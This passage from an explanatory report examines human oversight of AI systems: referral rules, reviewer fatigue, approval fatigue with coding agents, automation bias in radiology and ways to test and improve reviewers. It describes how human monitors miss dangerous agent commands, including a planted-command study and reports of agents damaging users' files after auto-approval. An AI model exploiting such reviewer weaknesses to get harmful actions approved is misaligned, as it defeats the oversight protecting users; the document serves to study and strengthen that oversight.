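Two invented cases again use L = 1,000 and c = 5. The first is a blurred scan on which the machine has a 40% chance of error and the radiologist 38%. Reviewing it saves 400 − (380 + 5) = 15. The second is a clear scan of an unusual condition, on which the machine has a 15% chance of error and the radiologist 2%. Reviewing it saves 150 − (20 + 5) = 125. A hospital with time for one review should choose the second scan, although the machine is far more likely to be wrong about the first.

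Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested this idea on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers contained planted errors. The budget allowed for 144 reviews, or 20%. One method ranked answers only by how likely they were to be wrong. The other used

review value = risk × ease of correction × severity / review cost,

with the same risk scores. Wrong numbers counted as easy to correct because the right number was in the source. Claims that exaggerated how widely a finding applied counted as hard to correct.

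Under both methods, nearly all of the 144 reviews went to wrong answers. There were 360 wrong answers, so about 60% went unreviewed, the lowest share possible. Ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that could be corrected from the source, while ranking by review value selected about 102. After those corrections, 88.1% of the wrong answers remained when ranking by risk and 71.6% when ranking by review value.

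Despite this improvement, the errors that ranking by review value left behind were more severe overall. It found 93% of the wrong numbers but sent no exaggerated claims for review. The test also gave no credit for withholding an answer, although stopping a dangerous answer that a reviewer cannot correct may be more valuable than correcting a small mistake in a table. No people took part in the test. Park and colleagues decided in advance which types of error were easy to correct, so an organization would have to measure this with its own reviewers.

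### A test on river temperatures

Yu and colleagues also tested how much the reviewer's accuracy matters. They used a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon. They trained it on weather and river-flow records from before 2011, and it was right on 92.7% of 1,208 days from 2015 onward.

They assumed that missing a warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and a review costs 1. If the reviewer is always right, a day the program predicts will be cool should go to a person when the chance of error is above 1%, because the error would be a miss. For a day it predicts will be warm, the error would be a false alarm, and the threshold is 33%. The costs are illustrative, not measurements of how a warm day affects the salmon.

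A second program, EcoTrust, estimated the chance of error from six kinds of signal, such as the predictor's confidence and how unusual the day's data were. It referred 44% of days. The results depended on how accurate the reviewer was:

| Who decides the referred days | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| The machine (no review) | 92.7% |
| A reviewer who is right 90% of the time | 91.3% |
| A reviewer who is right 95% of the time | 93.6% |

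Referral therefore made the team less accurate than the machine alone when the reviewer was right 90% of the time. Referral changed nothing on the other days, so the reviewer could raise overall accuracy only by exceeding the machine's own accuracy on the referred days, which was 93.05%. The machine was about as accurate on those days as on the rest because the rule, to avoid a few serious misses, referred many days that were probably cool.

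Cost can fall even when accuracy falls. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, and a rule that took this into account, accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the cost per day also fell, from about 2.6 for the machine alone to 1.56, because the reviewer caught some of the misses. Before hiring that reviewer, though, the river's managers should consider adjusting the machine. When Yu and colleagues made the machine more likely to predict a warm day, the cost fell to 0.596 with no review. EcoTrust with a perfect reviewer had only a slightly lower cost, at 0.567.

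Chow's much simpler rule, which used only the predictor's confidence, had a lower cost than either. It referred 31% of days, and its cost was 0.416 with a perfect reviewer. EcoTrust ranked errors slightly better (AUROC 0.889 against 0.869), but a better ranking doesn't guarantee a better threshold for referral. EcoTrust had to estimate whether the chance of error was above or below 1%, with only 1,195 training examples.

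When Yu and colleagues moved the program to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A separate check detected that the data differed from the training data and referred all the days to a person. Reviewing every day was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, assuming a perfect reviewer with unlimited time. When the researchers fixed the number of reviews, no method of ranking the days was consistently best. A machine may be able to detect unfamiliar conditions but not which of its outputs are wrong.

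All these tests used a simulated reviewer that made errors at random, equally often on easy and hard days. Real people probably make more errors on hard days. If the machine refers those days, estimates based on a reviewer's average accuracy will overstate the benefit of referral.

### When reliability falls with load

So far the reviewer's error rate has stayed the same however many cases arrive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, lets it rise with the workload. The setting is a coding agent that asks a person to approve risky actions, such as deleting files. The reviewer's reliability on case number n is

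r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the review capacity C. Each case beyond that lowers the reviewer's reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

Suppose a reviewer has 125 cases and a capacity of 50, and the dangerous cases are spread evenly. If the reviewer checks every case, their reliability starts to fall at case 51 and reaches its lowest level at case 90. On average, they miss about 35% of the dangerous cases.

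Now suppose a filter clears 63 cases automatically and sends the other 62 to the person. It makes mistakes, and 10% of the dangerous cases are among those it clears. The reviewer is overloaded for only the last 12 cases and misses about 2.5% of the dangerous ones he or she sees. The total missed is

10% + 90% × 2.5% ≈ 12%.

Halving the number of reviews cut misses by about two-thirds, even with an imperfect filter. Reviewing everything would be the better choice only if the filter wrongly cleared more than about a third of the dangerous cases.

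The formula also shows that the simple referral rule leaves out how a review reduces the attention given to later cases. Adding a case early in the day pushes every later case one place back, which makes each case in the declining stretch two percentage points less likely to get a proper check. If ten dangerous cases fall in that stretch, the reviewer can expect to catch 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 fewer of them. The extra review is therefore worthwhile only if the added case has more than a 20% chance of being dangerous, even though the reviewer is still fresh and the review takes little time.

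Turan tested the formula on 125 actions by coding agents. An AI model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer checked those above a threshold. Turan then looked for the referral rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through:

| Review capacity | Best referral rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Missed when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
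| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring everything was worse than using the best referral rate at all three capacities. These rates should not guide real systems, because Turan deliberately chose difficult examples, and 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. Where only one action in a thousand is dangerous, the best referral rate could be far lower.

The labels are also open to dispute. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. When an AI model judged the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of judgments agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

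Turan's result that too much review is harmful follows from the assumption that reliability collapses beyond a certain load. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study of real reviewers. In another simulation, reported in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the best approval policy changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, and fewer requests helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. Malicious people can also exploit fatigue, so an organization should not assume that dangerous cases will arrive while its reviewers are fresh.

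### Referral that takes fatigue into account

A fixed threshold for referring cases to a person is the same for the first case of the day as for the hundredth. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, FALCON, that uses the number of cases the person has already handled in deciding whom to ask. It may refer a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave an equally hard one to the machine once the reviewer is tired.

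FALCON's simulated reviewers improve at first as they warm up, then decline along an S-shaped curve. Once past the peak, accuracy after n cases is

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))).

Here w_peak is the best accuracy, w_base is the level accuracy eventually falls to, m is the midpoint of the decline and k sets its steepness. In a session of 200 cases, one example reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, peaks after 10 cases, falls to 85% by case 75 and ends near 70%.

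The system learns by trial and error. It processes long series of images and receives a reward for each correct final decision and a penalty for referring more or fewer cases than budgeted. Because each referral tires the reviewer, the system has to learn to save some of the reviewer's attention for later cases.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods that all treat the person's accuracy as constant. They scored each method by its average accuracy across all possible divisions of work, from the person deciding everything to the machine deciding everything. On four sets of images, including slides of colon tissue, FALCON scored 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than the best earlier method.

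They also varied how quickly the reviewer tired, using a set of images of everyday objects. These are the scores when they trained each method for the fatigue pattern in question:

| Simulated reviewer | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Barely tires | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| Tires normally | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Tires rapidly | 67.4 | 72.4 |

Keeping track of fatigue added less than one point when the reviewer barely tired and five points when the reviewer tired rapidly. An organization whose reviewers handle a few dozen varied cases a day may therefore gain little from such a system.

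Like Turan's result, the FALCON result comes from a simulated reviewer. The simulation assumes that every case is equally tiring and that the reviewer doesn't recover until the next session, although a half-hour break fully restored performance in Mackworth's clock experiments. Another test based the decline on measurements from real radiologists, but a computer still generated the individual decisions.

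### Alarm fatigue and tired readers

Research on real people shows that heavy review loads do cause problems, but the size and speed of the effect vary a great deal.

The best-known example is alarm fatigue in hospitals, where frequent false alarms slow the response to genuine ones. An intensive-care bed can produce 350 alarms in a day, of which only about 2 to 52 would be genuine.

The referral rule helps to explain how hospitals get into this position. Even at the lower end of that range, an alarm has a 0.6% chance of being genuine. With L = 1,000 and c = 5, that is just above the threshold for a perfect reviewer, so each alarm looks worth a nurse's attention on its own. The harm comes from the total number of alarms, and someone who sets the limits for one monitor at a time has no reason to notice that the nurse can't answer them all.

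A 1997 study by Cowley and Gale directly measured how radiologists' performance declined as they read mammograms. Their rate of correct recalls (roughly, the share of abnormal cases they picked out) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues took their realistic fatigue curve from this study. The loss is serious, but it averages only 0.12 percentage points per reading, while the simulated reviewer in Turan's formula loses two points per case after reaching capacity. The radiologists also missed more than a fifth of abnormal cases at the start, when Turan's reviewer would have been perfect.

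### Approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file, so they now produce a great deal of evidence about approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

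High approval rates alone are weak evidence of fatigue. If 97% of requests are safe, an ideal reviewer would approve 97% of them. OpenAI reports that an automated reviewer for its own coding agent approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, and a program doesn't get tired. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans come up less often than single commands and give users more to disagree with.

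For an Anthropic experiment, a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands, so most of them were recognizable as dangerous.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even the early catch rate was below 20%, the lowest that Turan's formula allows, so sending testers fewer requests would not by itself have made them good reviewers.

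There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic published them to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated checker. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and people protecting their own files might be more careful. But the testers caught so few dangerous commands that ordinary users could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

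Some users avoid requests for approval altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, for example because the user had turned off the requests to avoid answering hundreds per session.

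In 31 cases, the request did not tell the user enough. For instance, an agent may ask to run a short, ordinary-looking setup command that starts a script, and the script can contain anything. Even a well-rested user who reads every word of that request can't judge whether it is safe. In the referral rule, h is therefore high from the first case, and reducing the workload won't lower it.

Reviewers' behavior also appears to change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of people's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Comparing each person's earlier and later reviews showed a smaller rise in approvals, from 30.1%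 to 36.8%.

Yu, Jia and colleagues think the reviewers had become used to approving. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, and better code would lead to both more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of code quality. They argue that reviewers who had only adjusted their trust would have kept inspecting as closely as before. That may be true, but a person who closely inspects good code has little to comment on. The median time before a review arrived also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which could mean longer queues or more careful reading.

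### How the best referral rate depends on the reviewer

We can apply these measurements to the earlier example of 125 cases, with the same filter that clears half of them and wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. The illustration is rough because mammograms and computer commands are very different. It assumes that the mammogram readers' decline is steady and continues past 100 readings, and that the coding testers catch 17% of dangerous cases among the first 50 and 5% after that.

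| Reviewer | Dangerous cases missed, all 125 reviewed | Missed, 62 reviewed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity 50 | 35% | 12% |
| Mammogram readers | 30% | 33% |
| Coding testers | 90% | 87% |

The filter greatly reduces misses with Turan's simulated reviewer but slightly increases them with the mammogram readers. These readers tire so slowly that a lighter load helps them catch fewer extra dangerous cases than the filter wrongly clears. For them, filtering would reduce misses only if it wrongly cleared fewer than about 5% of dangerous cases. The coding testers do a little better with fewer cases, but they miss so many that the referral rate is not the main problem.

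The argument for sending reviewers fewer cases therefore depends on how quickly they tire and how many dangerous cases the filter misses. An organization can measure fatigue by planting test cases at different points in a shift, and the filter's misses by having rested reviewers check a random sample of the cases it clears.

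## Why people approve wrong outputs, and what helps

Giving reviewers fewer cases helps little if they approve wrong outputs even when rested, as most of the coding testers did. Much of the research on why this happens comes from medicine, where experimenters can show doctors a deliberately wrong AI answer and count how many accept it.

### From the screen to the decision

Suppose a program analyzes a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and refers it to a radiologist because the program's confidence is low. Beside the image, the radiologist sees a suggested rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks.

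An AI's suggestion can influence a radiologist before they have formed their own view. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who starts from "probably benign" may look for signs that a lump is harmless and give less weight to signs that it is not. Anchoring is one cause of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) consider the bias difficult to combat because it also has technical and social causes, and these interact.

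The radiologist then has to decide how closely to check the program's output. A proper check means examining the whole image, which takes about as long as reading it without the program. If the program is right 96% of the time, 24 checks out of 25 will change nothing, so the radiologist is constantly tempted to skip them.

If the radiologist does check and disagrees, deferring to the machine can still be reasonable. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the person is right with probability q and the machine with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the machine is right is

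a(1 − q) / (a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q).

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a machine does so 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine has an 86% chance of being right, so the person should accept its answer. If the machine's accuracy has dropped to 50%, that chance is only 20%, and the person should override it. The right decision depends on the machine's current accuracy, which the screen may not show.

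People who recognize an error may still take the wrong action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which residents (doctors in specialist training) assessed breast images alongside AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of cases where the estimate was wrong but the residents classified the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate. A hospital that checked only the classifications would miss these changes.

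An AI's answer can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when residents changed a rating after seeing AI output, it was sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment.

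### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output, for example by calling a healthy woman back for more tests because of a false mark on her mammogram. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the software gave no signal, for example by missing a cancer the software did not mark.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

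| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these mammograms wrong. The table compares results when the AI's suggestion was right and when it was wrong, not results with and without AI. The images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, which could explain some of the gap.

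*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* compares nine doctors' readings of the same 20 brain scans with and without AI help in finding aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave 19 normal ratings either way.

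Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British breast screening program as they assessed 60 mammograms, first without AI and then with it at least six weeks later. The test set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about ten) without AI but only 39% (five or six) with it. Practice should have improved the second reading, so the order is unlikely to explain the drop.

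The readers also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eye) on those images, 0.44 per second instead of 0.47, or about one fewer over a 30-second reading. Such a small change hardly seems enough to explain four or five missed cancers, so readers may have looked at some of them and dismissed them because they were not marked.

False marks had the opposite effect from the one in the other two experiments. On 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the median reader correctly cleared 21% without AI and 39% with it. Low suspicion scores may have reassured readers about something that had looked suspicious. Each mark carried a score from 0 to 100, and marks appeared from a score of 10 upward. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, with marks scored 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without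 AI, but only two did with it. The results may also differ because these readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and because Dratsch and colleagues had first shown their radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row.

Automation bias does not mean that AI makes people worse overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray examinations before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at any error rate, the feedback would help on average as long as the AI was right more than 26% of the time:

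4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8) = 0.26.

The figure is about 42% for the students in the study, who lost 9.6 points when the AI was wrong. Most medical AI easily exceeds both figures. Experiments on automation bias include far more errors than doctors normally encounter, so that researchers have enough to study.

People using AI do better in tests with fewer planted errors. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* describes 12 radiologists who detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at actual lesions. Reading took about 30 seconds per case with or without AI, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that 60 general radiologists using AI detected cancers at a similar rate to specialists. But an overseer must also catch the machine's errors, and average accuracy can improve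 even when the overseer misses them.

### The heart-sound trial

Most of the experiments described so far measured how people respond to individual wrong answers. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026). The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors.

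Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a visual display of the sound on the screen. The instructions said that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had edited its answers so that it got worse over four blocks of ten:

| Block | AI accuracy | False alarms | Missed abnormal sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
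| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 |

In the last block, the sound and the display also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the second arrangement cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they get advice.

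Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they caught some of the AI's errors and did better than it did alone, but they did worse than the second group had done before seeing the AI's answers. The AI therefore made participants less accurate than they would have been without it.

Afterward, only six of the 48 people (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong.

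The participants received no feedback on individual answers, so their main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them. A physician who is right 80% of the time would expect 2.6 disagreements in the first block, 4.4 in the second, 5 in the third and 8 in the last. This large increase could mean that either the AI or the physician is making more mistakes, and a physician who believes the 96% figure may conclude that the mistakes are their own. The participants' ratings fit this account. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although these were no less accurate than before, and their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation only tentatively.

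Judging before seeing the AI's answer showed no benefit. In the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, the group that judged first was right in 52% of cases and agreed with the AI in 48%. The group that saw the AI's answer first was right in 65% and agreed with the AI in 35%. The spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the gap of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so judging first may not have done harm.

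The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have affected the results, although participants' accuracy before they saw the AI's answers held steady. The mismatched sound and display may have confused people in the last block. Doctors in a clinic would have other information about the patient, but a real system's performance would probably decline more subtly, and its users would be busier.

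### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest summary of such experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results below use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A positive number means the combination did better.

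| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI assistance, but when the AI alone outperformed them, their involvement usually made the results worse than the AI's own. One research group cited by Vaccaro and colleagues found both patterns in similar experiments. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

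The first block of the heart-sound trial fits this pattern, because the AI was accurate and people lowered its accuracy. The later blocks do not fit, because people were then better than the AI, yet the combination did worse than they had done alone. This is probably because the participants had an outdated idea of the AI's accuracy, and being better than the AI may help only if people know they are. In the bird experiment, some participants saw a description of how accurate the AI was on that type of image, whereas the heart-sound participants had a figure that became more misleading with every block.

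The experiments behind these averages also varied widely in their results, and they tested older AI systems. As AI outperforms people at more tasks, combining the two will more often be less accurate than using the AI alone.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the person and the AI only the parts of a task that each does better. Only three experiments had tried this. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether the approach helps. Referral applies a similar idea to whole cases.

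### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing failed in the heart-sound trial even though Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had reported in 2021 that it can reduce overreliance on AI. A mammography experiment led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane also found little benefit from having radiologists judge before seeing the AI's rating. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and that the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling them. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of 180 readings when they saw the AI's rating first, and changed a correct rating to match the wrong advice in 33.9% when they judged first.

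Judging a case before seeing the machine's answer keeps that answer from anchoring the person's first judgment, but the person can still switch to it afterwards. As the formula above shows, they have good reason to switch if they believe the machine is more accurate. Judging first may be more effective at preventing errors caused by carelessness than those caused by misplaced trust.

Judging first also adds work. In the heart-sound trial, each participant who judged first made 80 decisions about 40 recordings. But judging first keeps people practicing the skill, which may protect them from losing it.

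The initial answers are also useful to the organization. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Even before anyone knows the right answers, the records show how often doctors and the AI disagree. If doctors are right 80% of the time, a fall in the AI's accuracy from 96% to 90% would raise the disagreement rate from about 22% to 26%. No single doctor would notice, but across 1,000 cases the rise would be hard to attribute to chance. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a failing system.

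### Confidence scores and explanations

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. One possible reason confidence scores didn't help is that they are often almost as high for a machine's errors as for its correct answers.

A score on each mark may help a reader dismiss a false one, as in the British experiment, but it can't help with a missed cancer, which has no mark and therefore no score. Lowering the AI's threshold would make it mark more places, but readers would need more time. In that experiment, they took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more, though some of the difference is probably due to more complicated images. The researchers still advise developers to reduce missed cancers without increasing the number of marks, which would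 require a better program and not just a lower threshold.

Explanations helped much more in Pesapane's experiment. In a third round, the radiologists also saw heatmaps, which color the areas that most influenced the AI. They then followed wrong advice in 17.8% of readings when the AI's rating came first and 17.2% when they judged first, about half the earlier rates. After statistical adjustment, the effect was smaller but still clear, with the odds of following wrong advice falling by about 40%.

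This result may differ from the meta-analysis because of how the researchers created the errors. They changed the rating after the AI had analyzed the image. If the heatmap still came from the original analysis, it could contradict the false rating and reveal the error. When an AI makes a genuine mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may make the mistake look convincing. The radiologists also saw the heatmaps last, after a full round of working with the AI, and may have learned by then to be wary of it. The experiment included only six radiologists at one center, so it justifies testing heatmaps on genuine AI errors but not relying on them.

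### Robots that ask questions

Another approach is for a robot to ask its supervisor for advice it does not need, so that the supervisor stays aware of what the robot is doing. *I Need Your Help... or Do I?* (Roy, Smith and colleagues, 2023) calls this "performative autonomy".

An online experiment tested the idea with a simulation of a cargo robot on the International Space Station. Participants watched the robot for eight minutes while doing a memory task with numbers, which was easy for some and hard for others. Every 80 seconds, the robot found a storage berth blocked. Depending on the group, it solved the problem silently, proposed a solution and asked for a yes or no, or asked an open question about which option to choose. From time to time, the screen went blank and participants had to say which of three berths was blocked.

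In the first experiment, with 263 people, the robot always knew the best solution. People who got open questions identified the blocked berth 62% of the time, those who got yes-or-no questions 60%, and those with the silent robot 44%. Guessing would give 33%. The questions did not change how heavy people felt their workload was, even when the memory task was hard.

In the second experiment, with 318 people, the robot was often wrong about which berth was blocked or where to put the cargo. The benefit mostly disappeared:

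| Memory task | Silent robot | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| Hard | 38% | 38% | 57% |

Open questions improved people's awareness only when they were busy, and yes-or-no questions reduced awareness when people were not busy. People also answered open questions correctly more often than yes-or-no questions (78% against 54%) and faster (8.7 seconds against 15.9). Because the silent robot asked for no answers, the experiment does not show whether either kind of question led to better decisions than asking none.

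Anchoring could explain part of the difference, since only the yes-or-no question contains the robot's proposal. But a participant who rejected a proposal also had to answer a second question, which takes time and gives another chance to make a mistake. Roy and colleagues add that people may have spent effort working out whether the robot was at fault. Open questions, however, hide the robot's mistaken belief from the person who could correct it.

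Open questions resemble cognitive forcing, because the person decides without seeing the machine's answer. But the robot then acts on the person's choice, whereas the heart-sound participants saw the AI's answer afterward and could change their minds. This difference may explain why only one of the two methods helped, though the tasks were so different that only a direct comparison could settle it.

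The workload result also needs some caution. Participants rated their workload on a single five-point question, and they did not rate the work as harder even though yes-or-no questions took them seven seconds longer to answer. A question every 80 seconds is manageable with one robot, but a person overseeing ten would get one every eight seconds.

### Planted test cases

None of these remedies shows an organization whether its own overseers catch errors. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that any executive who relies on human oversight should test it with planted errors, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for AI agents. The article is an opinion piece with no original data, but Dratsch and colleagues used the same method, and Anthropic's test with dangerous commands shows that the method can reveal a serious weakness.

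Planting known errors adds little work, but measuring a reviewer's catch rate takes time. If a reviewer handles 200 cases a day and two contain planted errors, they will have seen 50 planted errors after 25 working days. If they caught 40, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. That is enough to distinguish a good reviewer from one who approves nearly everything, but not to detect a slight decline. Pooling results across a team would give a usable estimate sooner.

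The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because obvious errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. The heart-sound trial shows that people can fail to notice even when a machine is always wrong. Someone also has to remove each planted error before it reaches a patient or customer. Planted errors measure how well reviewers detect mistakes. They may also improve detection, since people find more targets when targets are more common, but this is less certain.

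### Making oversight a better job

An overseer also has to want to find errors, which is hard when the work is dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests and then designed better screens for the job. They had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

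Many participants tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and check those areas, or to concentrate on borderline grades. Some picked tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may keep a person motivated but is a poor way to find errors. In the discussions, participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI made its decisions, a meaningful contribution to the result, and contact with other overseers and the AI.

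The paper draws twelve recommendations from these workshops and from research on job design. They fall under five headings: oversight should be stimulating, allow people to master it, leave them some autonomy, connect them with others and have a tolerable workload.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) reports on a three-month study of a real oversight job. Eight tutors in a university statistics course reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the task repetitive, and one called it "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

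In week 9, the researchers changed the screen so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their comments. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

The tutors liked the filter best because it let them choose more interesting conversations. Sharing gave them a sense of community. Most reported a greater feeling of mastery, but they still doubted whether their comments mattered, since the assistant had changed only once. All but one rated the work as sociable as before or less sociable, perhaps because sharing made them notice how little contact it involved.

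The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, and the study did not measure whether they found more of the assistant's errors. Improving the work could also make detection worse. If every tutor filters for interesting conversations, they may all miss the errors in the boring ones, so an organization that offers such a filter should also assign some cases at random.

The tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One tutor noticed that they had criticized the assistant in one conversation for something they wanted more of in another. Sharing conversations helped the tutors discuss such cases, but Faas, Dargasz and colleagues argue that no screen design can settle them. The lecturer or the assistant's provider has to decide how the assistant should behave, because until then each tutor checks it against a different standard.

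## One person supervising many machines: robotaxi remote assistance

Unlike a tutor, who can review last week's conversations at any convenient time, a person who remotely assists driverless cars has to respond to requests as they arrive, and several may arrive at once. The number of cars one person can serve depends on how often the cars request help, how long each response takes and how evenly the requests are spread over time.

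### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. The usual estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use as a measure of its autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate these times to the number of robots. In its common form, the estimate is

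fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

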